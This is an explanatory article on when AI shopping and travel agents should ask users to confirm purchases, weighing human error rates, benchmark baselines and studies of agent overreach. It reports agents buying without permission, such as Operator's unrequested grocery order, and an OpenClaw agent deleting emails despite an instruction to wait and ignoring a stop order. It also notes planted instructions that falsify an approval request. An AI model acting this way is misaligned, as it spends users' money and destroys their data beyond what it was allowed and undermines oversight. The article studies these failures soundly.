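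Planted instructions can also undermine the confirmation step. If the agent writes the approval request, the instructions that changed the purchase may also change its description, leading the user to approve a ticket that doesn't exist as described. Having ordinary software fill in the details would make this harder, but it wouldn't help a traveller who doesn't notice that the seller is wrong.

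## How does a competent human assistant compare?

A colleague who books a trip for someone may also choose the wrong date or misspell a name, and the traveller usually doesn't know how likely that is. A 2% error rate for an agent is well above the 0.8% break-even rate for a non-refundable ticket, but the agent may still make fewer mistakes than the person who would otherwise have made the booking.

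The closest measurements of human error come from clerks typing medical forms, industrial plant operators, travel agencies that airlines bill for mistakes, and students who took the same tests as AI agents. These measurements give only a rough idea of what a traveller should expect from a human assistant, because none of them covers how often an assistant books the wrong flight.

### Typing the date and finding the date

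*Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 93 papers from 1978 to 2008 on how accurately people handle research data. About 0.29% of fields were wrong when one person typed the data from a structured form, compared with 0.14% when two people typed the same form independently and a third settled the differences.

A return booking has about ten fields that matter: first name, surname, date of birth, origin, destination, two dates, two flights and a fare type. If each has a 0.29% chance of being wrong, 2.9% of bookings will contain at least one mistake. Double entry would lower that to 1.4%. Trained staff can do better even without double entry. *Quality control of phenotypic forms data* describes a diabetes study in which data-entry staff had to pass a certification test, and two had to repeat it because their accuracy was below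 99.5%. The staff's overall error rate was 0.1% per field, which would give a mistake in 1% of bookings.

These estimates treat errors as independent, but errors tend to cluster. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* describes a project whose staff entered the data twice to find typing errors. At one site they found 23,099 errors, about 15 per participant. If these had fallen at random, nearly every participant's record would have contained at least one, yet 56% of the records had none. The worst site had over 100 times as many errors per field as the best. Booking websites also prevent some mistakes by filling in saved passenger details and rejecting impossible dates. A rate of 1% to 3% is therefore probably too high for typing errors alone, although Garza and colleagues suspect that researchers were more likely to publish low error rates than high ones.

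For people, as for agents, working out what the traveller needs is probably riskier than entering it. When people had to find information in medical records instead of copying it from a form, Garza and colleagues found errors in 6.57% of fields, with individual results ranging from 0.7% to 27.8%. An assistant who searches an email thread for a meeting's start time does similar work, although most calendars are better organised than medical records.

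According to *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, entering data twice catches far more errors than reading it aloud or looking it over, even when the same person does both entries. An assistant who goes back to the original email, works out the date again and compares it with the ticket should therefore catch more mistakes than one who rereads the checkout page.

### Error rates from engineering

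Engineers who assess nuclear plants and other hazardous sites have long needed to estimate how likely people are to make errors, and two of their methods are widely known. THERP (technique for human error-rate prediction) divides a job into steps and gives each step a nominal error probability, which is the probability before adjusting for local conditions. HEART (human error assessment and reduction technique) starts from a short list of generic tasks.

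Booking a flight could fit several entries on HEART's list. A routine, highly practised task that needs little skill has a nominal error probability of 2%. A simple task that someone does quickly or with scant attention has 9%. A completely familiar task has only 0.04%, provided that a motivated expert performs it several times an hour and has time to correct mistakes. The assessor then adjusts the figure for each unfavourable condition:

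adjusted probability = nominal probability × [(m − 1) × a + 1]

Here m is the largest factor by which the condition can multiply the error rate, and a is the assessor's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how strongly the condition applies. For a shortage of time, m is 11. If an assistant is slightly rushed and a is 0.1, the multiplier is 2, so the 2% error rate becomes 4%.

HEART's estimate can change by a factor of 50 or more depending on the category chosen, so it can't establish an assistant's error rate to within a percentage point. It is more useful for showing which conditions make errors more likely. The largest multiplier, 17, is for an unfamiliar situation that is potentially important but arises rarely. An assistant arranging a first trip with an infant should therefore be assigned a higher error rate than one who books the same route every month.

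THERP also has a rule for people who check each other's work. A checker using written instructions nominally misses 10% of errors. If the checker's judgement depends strongly on the first person's, the probability of missing an error rises to (1 + 0.1) / 2, or 55%. Much the same applies when an assistant rereads their own booking, or when a second copy of an agent's model reviews the agent's work.

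### What airlines bill travel agencies for

Airlines keep records of some of the mistakes professional travel agencies make when booking flights. When an airline finds a problem with a ticket an agency has issued, it can bill the agency with an agency debit memo. In 2013, the agencies that settled their sales through the American clearing house ARC received 472,000 of these memos, worth $169 million, according to Travel Market Report's *ARC Debit Memo Group to Focus on Standardization*.

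These figures don't give an error rate, because the number of tickets sold is missing and the memos cover more than booking mistakes. Commissions, fares and taxes accounted for 54% of the money. AltexSoft's *Agency debit memo* also lists unreported sales and disputed card payments among the causes, and neither has much to do with choosing the wrong flight. Some memos concern trivial slips, such as typing the letter O instead of a zero in a ticket's tour code. Others may be the airline's mistake. Agents quoted in Travel News' *Agents vent over third party ADMs* complain that outside auditors have a financial incentive to find errors and don't always understand the fare rules.

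The memos also omit the mistakes that matter most to travellers. If an agency books the 15th instead of the 8th and pays the correct fare, the airline loses nothing and has no reason to send a bill. Travellers' own mistakes are also poorly recorded. Passengers misspell names often enough that EU legislators have given them a right to free corrections, but the law doesn't show how often this happens.

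Debit memos are better evidence of how the travel trade keeps agents careful. Delta (2024) makes the travel agent responsible for the accuracy and completeness of each booking, and Delta's *Debit Memo Fees* (2025) states that an agency that breaks the rules may have to pay for the airline's loss. Agencies limit this risk by restricting who can issue tickets. Host agencies, which handle bookings for independent travel agents, don't give newcomers access to the professional reservation systems, according to Host Agency Reviews' *What is a Travel Agency Debit Memo?*.

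### Who set the human baselines?

A human baseline is people's measured performance on the same tasks as an agent, scored the same way. Developers often cite the baselines from *OSWorld* (2024), *WebArena* (2023) and *GAIA* (2023). OSWorld tests the use of desktop software, WebArena uses copies of shopping, discussion and other websites, and GAIA consists of questions that require research.

The agents' scores in the table come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), from Aigazine's *GPT-5.4 Surpasses the 72.4% Human Baseline in Computer-Use Benchmarks* and, for GAIA, from Princeton's reliability tests.

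| Benchmark | People tested | Human score | Agents' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Computer science students new to the tasks and the software | 72.4% | 86.0% (Claude Fable 5), 90.2% (best system) |
| WebArena | Five computer science graduate students | 78.2% | 67.3% (GPT-5.4) |
| GAIA | Paid annotators in the United States, most with a degree | 92% | 79.2% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |

The GPT-5.4 and Gemini scores are from the first half of 2026, and newer models have probably improved on them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) compares AI systems with humans on benchmarks including GAIA and WebArena, and concludes that the best systems now approach or exceed human performance on some tasks.

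None of the three rows is an exact comparison. The students took the original OSWorld, but the agents' scores are for a revised version that XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) announced more than a year later. The GPT-5.4 score is also for a revised version of WebArena, while the graduate students attempted only 170 of the 812 original tasks. For GAIA, the annotators answered all the questions, while Princeton tested agents on 165 of them.

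Human scores also depend on who is tested. Students in the OSWorld study completed 88% of 100 WebArena tasks, ten percentage points more than the graduate students in the WebArena study. Half of the graduate students' failures came from misreading the request or leaving the work incomplete. One person, for example, gave the distance of a journey instead of the travel time. *WebATLAS* (2025) attributes the lower score to tasks that nobody can complete, but that is at most part of the explanation, because WebArena includes some impossible tasks on purpose and the graduate students correctly identified every one they were given.

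In *VisualWebArena* (2024), which adds images to the same kind of task, seven college students completed 88.7% of 230 tasks and made similar mistakes. One put an item in the shopping cart instead of on the wish list. Others gave up on a long search after five or ten minutes, or didn't look through every page to find the cheapest product. A person comparing fares to Denver could easily stop too soon in the same way, while an agent has no such reason to stop.

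GAIA's 92% human score is a by-product of checking the questions. Two annotators answered each new question independently, and the researchers kept it if both agreed with its author, or if one did and the other had clearly made a mistake. They calculated the score only from the questions they kept, so a question that both annotators got wrong would not have counted, and the score may be slightly too high. The score is also weak evidence about purchases, because GAIA doesn't require anyone to book anything.

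The Sierra, Princeton and Japanese results on simulated airline tasks include scores for agents but none for airline staff. Zhou and colleagues brought 451 people into those simulations, but only as customers. An agent that passes 90% of the airline tasks may therefore be better or worse at them than a trained employee.

### Why a test-taker is a poor stand-in for an assistant

The students tested in OSWorld had basic computer skills but had never used the software before. They were working for strangers on tasks that typically took two minutes, and a mistake wouldn't make anyone miss a meeting. They failed 28% of the tasks, and an assistant who failed at that share of a traveller's bookings would soon lose the job. Beating the students' score is good evidence of an agent's capability, but even the best system, which scores 90.2%, has a failure rate about 12 times the break-even rate for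 a non-refundable ticket.

Practice improves human performance in ways these baselines miss. WebArena acknowledges that people with other backgrounds might score differently, since many of its tasks require specialized knowledge, such as what a "merge request" is in a programmer's tools. An experienced assistant has the equivalent knowledge about flights, including which fares allow no changes, which Chicago airport is closer to the office, and what the airline's website does after a payment fails.

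People have a larger advantage on longer tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) contains 108 jobs, such as an expense claim that depends on receipts, bank records and an email that arrives halfway through. A skilled person typically needs about 1.6 hours for each job, and the best agent in the original study completed 20.6% of them. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2* later recorded a best result of 32.0%, although agents earned more than 75% in partial credit. Different releases of the benchmark make these scores hard to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6%, presumably in partial credit, at about 40 minutes per task, which is faster than a skilled person. A high partial-credit score may mean little for flight booking, because a ticket for the wrong date is of little use to the traveller even if the other details are correct.

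Booking a simple flight is closer to the two-minute tasks than to the expense claim, though that may not be true of booking a family trip that has to fit around two school calendars and a relative's surgery.

### What else does a good assistant offer?

An assistant who knows the traveller can fill many gaps in a request from memory. An agent can match this where there is a written record, and may do better. It can read every past itinerary before each booking, while a person will rely on memory or look at the last two. But the agent will miss a preference the traveller mentioned only in conversation, and it may not identify which of 40 old trips is a sensible precedent.

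A good assistant also knows when to ask. *OSUniverse* (2025) objects that OSWorld gives agents vague instructions but doesn't let them ask the clarifying questions a person would. That may have lowered the agents' scores unfairly. *OSWorld 2.0* provides a simulated user who can answer questions, but agents still tended to guess. Yet the professionals who tried the simulated office jobs in *CoworkerBench* showed no more discretion than the average agent, which suggests that discretion comes largely from knowing the employer. If so, an agent could acquire some of it over months of corrections, as a new assistant does.

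Agents have the most room to improve in noticing and repairing mistakes. In *OSWorld 2.0*, they spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own errors. A careful assistant rereads the airline's confirmation email, notices the wrong date and calls the airline that afternoon. Catching errors early lowers the average loss from a wrong ticket, L in the break-even formula, so an assistant can make as many initial mistakes as an agent and still cost the traveller less. But a developer can make an agent do the same after every booking, at any hour. If the airline offers refunds for 24 hours, an agent that checks within a minute has almost all of that time left. The check should start again from the traveller's original request, or it will miss cases where the agent misread that request.

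A human assistant who makes a mistake has to explain it to the traveller, and may lose the traveller's trust or their own job. A travel agency may have to pay for the mistake. These consequences give people a reason to be careful before buying and to admit mistakes afterwards. An AI agent loses nothing when a traveller misses a meeting, but the company that operates it can. Answerability for the agent's mistakes therefore depends on what that company has promised and what the law requires of it, rather than on how capable the agent is.

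Holding human assistants accountable has limits too. A junior employee who books a $5,000 cruise for the wrong date probably won't repay the money, and one who fears punishment may hide the mistake until it is too late to cancel. An agent that reliably reported its own errors would be better in that respect.

### A fair trial

No comparison between students and agents can settle whether an agent is as reliable as a good assistant. A direct trial could.

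The agent and the human assistants should get the same unedited requests from real travellers, including those with shorthand like "fri am" or no return date. They should also get the same background, such as the traveller's calendar, past trips and loyalty accounts. If the assistants have worked with these travellers for years and the agent has never met them, the trial measures familiarity as well as skill. An employer may want to measure both, but the result will apply less to a traveller who has no assistant.

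The agent and the human assistant must both be free to ask questions, but each question should count as a cost, because otherwise the agent could outperform the assistant by asking about everything. At $2 per question, the figure used earlier for a confirmation, an agent that asks three questions per trip costs the traveller $6 before it makes any mistakes. The traveller's answers need to be recorded so that the agent and the assistant get the same answer to the same question.

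The scorers should see the request, the answers and the final ticket in a standard layout, without knowing who made the booking. They should record the type of error and its likely consequences, because a missed cruise is much worse than a misspelt middle name. They should count abandoned bookings separately from wrong ones. The traveller should judge whether the agent or human assistant overreached, since only the traveller knows whether they would have accepted a Monday flight.

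*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks from AI. When people are tested for comparison, it asks developers to state how many took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and how their conditions differed from the AI system's. A claim that an agent "beats human assistants" means little without those details.

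### Why the trial needs about 4,800 bookings

Suppose both sides get 2% of bookings wrong, and the traveller would tolerate an agent that is up to one percentage point worse. The number of bookings needed on each side is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and δ is the tolerated difference. The 1.645 comes from a one-sided 5% test, which limits to 5% the chance of passing an agent that is really a full point worse. The 0.842 comes from 80% power, an 80% chance of passing an agent that is really just as good. With both error rates at 0.02 and δ at 0.01, n is about 2,400. That makes 4,800 bookings in total, with an expected 48 errors on each side.

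This is much larger than the 300 error-free bookings that would show an error rate below 1%, because the trial has to estimate two error rates and distinguish them. The result is also sensitive to the assumptions:

| True error rate, assistants | True error rate, agent | Tolerated difference | Bookings per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 1 point | 2,400 |
| 2% | 2% | 0.5 points | 9,700 |
| 2% | 1.5% | 1 point | 950 |
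| 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.4 points | 6,100 |

A one-point tolerance would allow the agent to make 50% more errors than the assistants. At $300 per wrong ticket, the extra percentage point of errors costs the traveller an average of $3 per booking. That may be a good deal for someone who would otherwise pay an assistant $7.50 for 15 minutes' work at $30 an hour, but it is a bad one for a traveller whose colleague books trips as a favour.

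Even 2,400 human bookings may not be enough, because some assistants are more careful than others. If 24 assistants each make 100 bookings, and the correlation between bookings by the same person is only 0.01, the standard correction roughly doubles the number of human bookings needed. Recruiting many assistants for a few bookings each is better than asking a few to make hundreds.

Weighting errors by cost requires an even larger trial. Suppose 19 in 20 wrong tickets cost $300 and the other costs $5,000, as in the cruise example. A few missed cruises can decide the result, so testing the average loss with an equivalent tolerance takes about 11,500 bookings per side. A more practical trial would count all errors in its main comparison and include extra high-stakes trips in a separate comparison.

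### Cheaper ways to compare

Buying 4,800 tickets at $230 each would cost about $1.1 million. Stopping both the AI agent and the human assistants at the payment page would avoid most of that cost, but the trial would then miss double purchases and tickets that never arrive. Those failures could be tested separately on a copy of a booking site.

Giving the agent and the assistants the same requests can also reduce the number the trial needs, but only if they tend to fail on the same ones. The number depends on the share of requests that exactly one side gets wrong. If each side errs on 2% of requests and the errors are unrelated, that share is 3.9%, and the trial still needs about 2,400 requests. If half of each side's errors fall on the same difficult requests, the share is 2%, and the trial needs about 1,240.

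In another design, the assistants do their ordinary work while the agent prepares a proposal for each trip without buying anything. This costs little because the company needs those trips booked anyway. The scorers can concentrate on the trips where the two disagree. If they disagree on 15% of 2,400 trips, that leaves 360 to examine. The scorers should still check a random sample of the others, since the assistant and the agent may both have wrongly taken "Tuesday" to mean the 15th.

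To show a traveller whether the agent can be trusted to book flights without confirmation, a trial must have the assistant book without seeing the agent's proposal. An assistant who sees it may copy its mistakes or correct them, and the trial will then measure how well the assistant and agent work together. An employer who plans to keep the assistant may want that information instead.

A developer who ran this second design continuously would also learn which trips cause disagreement. The agent could then start booking the simple trips while people keep booking the rest.

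### Is matching a human assistant enough?

The argument for accepting human-level reliability is that travellers already let assistants buy tickets without showing them every checkout page. If an agent's mistakes are no more frequent or expensive than an assistant's, requiring confirmation only for the agent adds work for the traveller without a matching benefit. Waiting for perfect agents would also deprive people who can't afford an assistant of help as good as executives get.

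The main reply is that a model that misreads a calendar will repeat the same mistake for every customer until someone fixes it, whereas 10,000 human assistants would misread calendars in different ways on different days.

At a 2% error rate, ten million bookings produce 200,000 wrong tickets on average, whether people or agents make the bookings. Each traveller's risk is still 2%, however many others face it at the same time. A large total number of errors is therefore not, by itself, a reason to trust agents less than human assistants.

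Shared errors do more harm when they make each other more expensive to fix. If an agent puts 3,000 people on the wrong day's flights, they will all call the same airline, and the remaining seats on the right day may sell out. A ticket that would cost $300 to replace after an isolated mistake could then cost far more. Shared errors can also affect the same people repeatedly. If a model mishandles a family's infant booking, switching to another product built on that model won't help, whereas the family could find another human assistant.

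Shared errors also have an advantage. When one human assistant learns that an airline's site resets the date after a search, other assistants don't learn it too, but a developer who discovers the problem can correct the agent for every user. A single assistant would be unlikely to notice an error that affects one booking in 1,000. In a million agent bookings, the same error would occur 1,000 times, often enough for a company to find if it looks.

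Much therefore depends on how quickly the developer detects a new fault and how many bookings it affects before then. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 bookings a day, and an update causes it to buy the wrong ticket in 5% of them. If the developer takes two days to notice, 10,000 travellers get the wrong ticket. If only 1% of users have the update during those two days, 100 do. A developer that releases updates gradually and can stop purchases quickly can answer the objection well, but one that updates every user's agent overnight should have to show a lower error rate than a human assistant's.

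There is another reason that matching a human assistant's error rate doesn't justify booking without confirmation, and it would apply even if every agent made its errors independently. A human assistant who gets 2% of bookings wrong is also above the 0.8% break-even rate for a non-refundable ticket, so by the same arithmetic they should ask before buying, and many do. The assistants who can safely skip the question tend to be those who ask when they are unsure and fix their mistakes quickly. To match them, an agent needs those habits as well as the same average error rate.

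When the traveller can cancel for a full refund and will notice a mistake promptly, the break-even error rate is about 10%. An agent that errs on 4% of such bookings may be worse than a good assistant and still be reliable enough to buy without asking.

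## Do agents know which purchases need approval?

A human assistant who seldom checks with the traveller still has to recognize which purchases need approval. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) tested whether AI models can do the same when they shop for clothes or book hotel rooms. Participants wanted to confirm the purchase in half the cases, but the models asked in only 4% and usually just bought the item.

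### When a suitable item still needs a question

A shopper who dislikes stiff, narrow shoes may not want her agent to buy a discounted pair with a wide toe without asking, even if the shoes suit her. The product page may not show how wide they really are, the sale may be final, the price may be high by her standards, or a low-stock notice may be the only reason to decide today. Shimizu and colleagues call these four factors warrant, reversibility, relative price and urgency. Most tests of shopping agents measure only whether the agent picked something the user would like.

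In the break-even formula, weak evidence raises the chance of a wrong purchase, a final sale or a high price raises the loss, and real urgency raises the harm from stopping to ask. But when the evidence about an item was weak, a low-stock notice made people more cautious, the opposite of what the formula would suggest for urgency. They may have taken the notice for sales pressure.

To separate the factors, the researchers began with scenarios in which everything was favourable: the item suited the shopper, the product information settled the shopper's main concern, returns were possible, the price was well below a stated limit, and there was plenty of stock. They then changed one detail at a time, keeping the item and request the same, so any change in a model's behaviour had to come from that detail. A few scenarios combined two or more changes. The clothing scenarios drew on real Amazon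 customer reviews. The hotel scenarios drew on Booking.com reviews about things like noise and cleanliness, and used free cancellation in place of returns.

Fifteen people judged the scenarios. Each played the shopper described on a card and chose the most they would let an agent do: "don't buy", "confirm first" or "buy automatically". One person judged all 270 scenarios and the other fourteen judged 60 each, for a total of 1,110 judgments. Sixteen models from four companies then faced the same choices. The models were told that the user had delegated the purchase, didn't want to hear from the agent unless truly necessary, and would consider the task unfinished if the agent only made a recommendation.

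### How often the models overstepped

The table shows, for six of the sixteen models, how often each bought an item automatically when the person judging the scenario would not have allowed it. For the last column, the researchers added a short list of that person's own rules to the model's instructions, such as "confirm first when non-returnable".

| Model | Bought without permission | With the person's rules |
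|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 61% | 19% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87% | 48% |

Rules helped every model, but they also made the models hold back more often on purchases the person would have been happy for them to make. The share of these missed purchases rose from 15% to 36%. The researchers derived each person's rules from the same scenarios they used for the test, so the last column shows how well a model follows rules that fit the case. That is easier than following rules a user wrote in advance, which may not cover the case.

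These rates partly reflect how closely the models followed their instructions, which pressed them to buy. Shimizu and colleagues checked this by varying the user's request over five levels. When the user wrote "if there is any doubt, ask me before purchasing", the models almost never bought an item on missing or conflicting evidence, but they also bought clothes in only 34% of the scenarios where everything was favourable. When the user wrote "don't bother checking with me", they bought on weak evidence about 40% of the time. It is debatable whether that is overreach, because the user had told them not to check.

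The wording of the request can't explain the difference between models. Even under the most permissive request, GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and most of the Gemini models declined nearly every purchase when the evidence for it was weak, while several small models declined almost none.

The models also reacted much more to whether an item exceeded an explicit price limit than to how far below the limit it was. They respected the limit almost perfectly, buying only 0.4% of the time when the item cost 120% of it. Below the limit, they bought more than 90% of the time unless the request was cautious, whether the item cost an eighth of the limit or nine tenths of it. In the Denver case, "under $400" should stop most of these models from paying $412, but they would probably buy a $389 ticket as readily as a $230 one.

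Refundability had the least reliable effect, though it matters most for flights. The models held back on 81% of non-refundable hotel rooms under the most cautious request but on only 10% under the most permissive. People nearly always wanted to confirm a final sale. A fare's refund terms are normally a labelled field in the booking data, so a developer could have ordinary software require approval for every non-refundable ticket instead of leaving the decision to the model.

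In 60% of the purchases made on weak evidence, the model had marked the evidence as missing or conflicting and bought anyway. Better calibration wouldn't have prevented those purchases. The agent also needs a mechanism that makes it ask the user when it is unsure.

Shimizu and colleagues added a second, cheaper model that read only the shopper's concern and the product information. If the information didn't settle the concern, the agent asked for confirmation instead of buying. This check caught every purchase based on weak evidence. Under the most permissive request, it produced 181 confirmations, compared with 657 for a policy of always asking. The task was easier than it would be on a real website because the researchers had made the evidence either clearly sufficient or clearly insufficient. The check also considers only the evidence, so it would let through a final-sale ticket with a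 good schedule.

### People draw the line in different places

The annotators often disagreed. Their agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed most about final sales, and least about prices and items that didn't suit the shopper's taste. Even when everything was favourable, they allowed an automatic purchase in 26 of 63 judgments, asked for confirmation in 33 and ruled the purchase out in four.

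No single setting could suit all of these people, so the researchers tried to learn which purchases each person would allow without approval. They used logistic regression, a simple statistical method that gives each factor a weight. After training on 30 to 40 of a person's judgments, it predicted that person's answers in other scenarios with a median accuracy of 0.79, ranging from 0.61 to 0.93 across individuals. A related version that also used other people's judgments did better overall than any of 80 combinations of a model and a request, even when the researchers picked a combination for each person.

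An accuracy of 79% is only 11 percentage points better than always guessing a person's most common answer, which would be right 68% of the time on average. The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences, since an unneeded question takes a few minutes and an unwanted purchase takes money. When the version that best balanced these mistakes predicted that someone would allow an automatic purchase, it was right about 65% of the time. An agent that relied on it would therefore lack permission for roughly a third of the purchases it made without asking. A developer could require a more confident prediction before the agent buys, but the agent would then ask more questions.

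Someone who flies once a month would also need about three years to approve or reject 30 to 40 tickets, unless the developer asked about imaginary trips at the start. Decisions about other purchases may not help. A predictor trained on one person's clothing judgments and tested on hotels, or the reverse, scored 0.31 to 0.32, no better than guessing among three answers. When trained and tested within one domain, it scored 0.83 to 0.91. The researchers tested this on only one person, a member of their own team. A traveller's hotel decisions might still help predict their flight decisions, because booking a hotel is more like booking a flight than buying shoes is.

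The annotators were also playing a role, applying their own standards to someone else's shopping history with no money at stake. Most came from the researchers' professional and academic circles, and two were or later became co-authors, although leaving those two out didn't change the main results. People might be stricter with their own money, or more relaxed after an agent had bought well for them a dozen times. The finding that people disagree seems the most likely to apply to flights, because the researchers could predict part of the disagreement from each person's other answers, which they couldn't have done if it came only from carelessness.

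### Two tickets to Denver

Suppose the agent finds two tickets that satisfy the Denver request. One is a refundable nonstop for $290 that lands two hours before the meeting. The other costs $180, is nonrefundable, and allows 40 minutes to change planes.

The nonstop flight resembles the scenarios in which everything was favourable. It gets the traveller to the meeting by 10, which is their main concern. The traveller can undo the purchase, the price is well under the limit, and there is no need to decide quickly. If the traveller has delegated such purchases, the agent should buy the ticket and report it immediately. If the traveller has said nothing, the agent should ask, since permission was withheld in more than half of the judgments even under these conditions.

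The cheaper ticket fails on two factors, and its low price doesn't make up for either. Its refund terms are worse, and the evidence that the traveller will arrive on time is weak. The timetable shows an arrival before 10, but a short delay on the first flight would make the traveller miss the meeting. A mistake is both more likely and more serious, because the traveller could miss the meeting as well as lose the $180.

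The models in the study might not have bought this ticket. Two warning signs together usually made them at least as cautious as the more serious sign alone. Scarcity was the exception. Under the most permissive request, a low-stock notice raised purchases on weak evidence by an average of 12 percentage points, and by 40 for the most affected model. Airlines and travel agencies often show "2 seats left at this price", so a developer should test an agent with that notice on the page.

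When a fare was suspiciously low for no stated reason and the seller was new and unrated, the better models declined to buy however the request was worded, while the weaker ones became more willing to buy as the wording relaxed. People were split almost evenly between wanting the agent to refuse and wanting it to check with the user first, and a smaller group would have let it buy. Few of the models asked a question, although that was the natural response to an offer that could be either a bargain or a fraud.

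### How many people would let an agent pay?

Few people say they want an agent to complete purchases on its own. The consulting company Accenture (2026) surveyed 25,590 consumers in 16 countries and found that 9% were open to fully autonomous shopping. In the same survey, 32% would let an agent decide what to buy if they made the payment themselves, and 74% would delegate routine tasks, such as negotiating a deal or pursuing a complaint, to an agent that strictly followed instructions.

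The wording of the question matters, because 74% of the same people said they would trust a personal agent more than their best friend to make a purchase for them. The 9% is more believable because Accenture advises companies on AI and has reason to emphasize consumers' enthusiasm. Travel surveys can show more willingness. In April 2025, 32% of Americans said they would let an AI assistant book their flights or hotels, but they may have imagined approving the ticket first.

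Gartner (2026), a research company, similarly concludes from its own survey that consumers want AI to compare prices and narrow down choices, but want to make the final decision themselves. In an earlier Gartner survey of 846 Americans, 54% of those who had used AI for a recent purchase said they had to double-check its accuracy.

In the most favourable scenarios Shimizu and colleagues tested, 41% of judgments allowed an automatic purchase, well above the 9% that they regard as consistent with their results. The low stakes of role-playing may explain some of the gap. Approving a particular returnable item at a good price is also easier than approving autonomous shopping in general, when people may be imagining the worst purchase an agent could make. If so, a product that asks users only once whether it may buy things by itself will be refused by many people who would gladly let it book a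 refundable nonstop flight.

### When the expected question never came

In two well-known incidents, the user had good reason to expect a question and the agent acted without one.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* records a $31.43 grocery purchase in 2025 by Operator, an early OpenAI agent that used websites through its own browser. Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post had asked it to compare egg prices. In his account, reproduced there, he logged Operator in to grocery delivery services without considering that this also gave it access to his saved credit cards. It found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, and he said it could add more eggs to see the final price. Operator switched to another service, Instacart, and Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, he got a purchase alert from his credit card app.

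OpenAI's safeguards required Operator to get the user's confirmation before a purchase. The company told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake, and that it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". Fowler had asked only for a comparison, so buying the eggs was clearly overreach, whatever their price. Permission to add items to a basket may have caused the error. A flight agent could make the same mistake if a traveller asked it to go as far as the payment page to see the total with a checked bag.

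The other incident involved email, but the same failure could affect purchases. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her main inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026). It deleted more than 200 emails. Yue used her phone to order it to stop, but it kept going, and she had to run to the computer to end it.

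The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue believes that the larger inbox triggered compaction, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. In compaction, the software condenses the earlier part of a long session so the model can keep working. If she is right, the summary probably left out her instruction to wait, and the risk of such an omission would grow with the length of the task. A traveller who tested an agent on a few quick bookings wouldn't see the problem, because an hour of comparing fares for a family trip produces far more text to condense than booking a single nonstop.

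Both incidents show that a confirmation step is weak if it depends on the same model that might make the mistake. The agents already had access to Fowler's saved card and Yue's inbox, so they could act without asking. The incidents don't show how often agents skip a confirmation.

### How often do OpenAI's newest agents skip approval?

OpenAI has since measured this kind of failure. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model in September, describes tests in simulated workplace software such as email, web browsers and sales tools. The tasks contained ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI counted unauthorized transactions, among other things. It ran the tests with and without the confirmation policy that users get by default. Under this policy, the model should stop for the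 user's approval before certain actions, such as purchases.

| Model | Unauthorized transactions without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorized transactions. This is true with or without the policy, but Astra's rate is 82% lower than Sol's without it and only 42% lower with it, which is how people use the models. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Terra does nearly as well as Astra. Giving Sol the policy reduced its rate almost as much as switching to Astra without the policy would.

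OpenAI designed the tasks to cause mistakes, so on ordinary requests Astra should buy a flight without permission less than 4.3% of the time, perhaps far less. But the tests resemble the situations in which a traveller most needs the agent to ask first, such as when two itineraries are similar and the instructions are unclear about who may approve what.

The figures also count only bad outcomes, not unnecessary questions, so an agent that stopped before every click would appear to make no mistakes. Shimizu and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake, which makes their study more informative about judgment, although it tested older models. To show that an agent knows which purchases need approval, a developer would have to report how many necessary and unnecessary questions it asked.

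At the end of September, OpenAI added results for dots, agents that run continuously on Astra and handle recurring work for a user. Dots have their own confirmation policy, which OpenAI changed after testers it had asked to attack the system found weaknesses in how dots sought confirmation. The changes fixed the problems in the scenarios OpenAI retested, including some in which the user had told the agent never to ask for permission.

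Dots coped fairly well when permissions changed during a task. They passed 45 of 49 such tests, including all 17 in which the change was explicit, though 17 cases are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 16% on explicit changes.

Agents did worse over a series of tasks. In another test, the limits on what the agent could do often changed between tasks without the user mentioning it, and the agent had to work them out from records and earlier decisions. OpenAI found moderate violations of those limits in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. None of the violations was severe, and OpenAI's examples are minor, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. For an AI travel agent that runs all year, the comparable mistake would be to treat a traveller's approval of one trip as permission to book the next.

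## Do people catch mistakes when asked to confirm?

An agent that stops before paying protects the traveller only if the traveller then spots the mistake. The break-even formula includes d, the chance that a user who is asked to confirm does so, and most of the examples so far use a d of 80%. In experiments, people usually catch a smaller share of mistakes than that, sometimes much smaller.

### Extras that nobody asked for

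In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day before a trip. The agent attempted the same 18 actions for everyone. Eleven were needed for the assigned tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as adding $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

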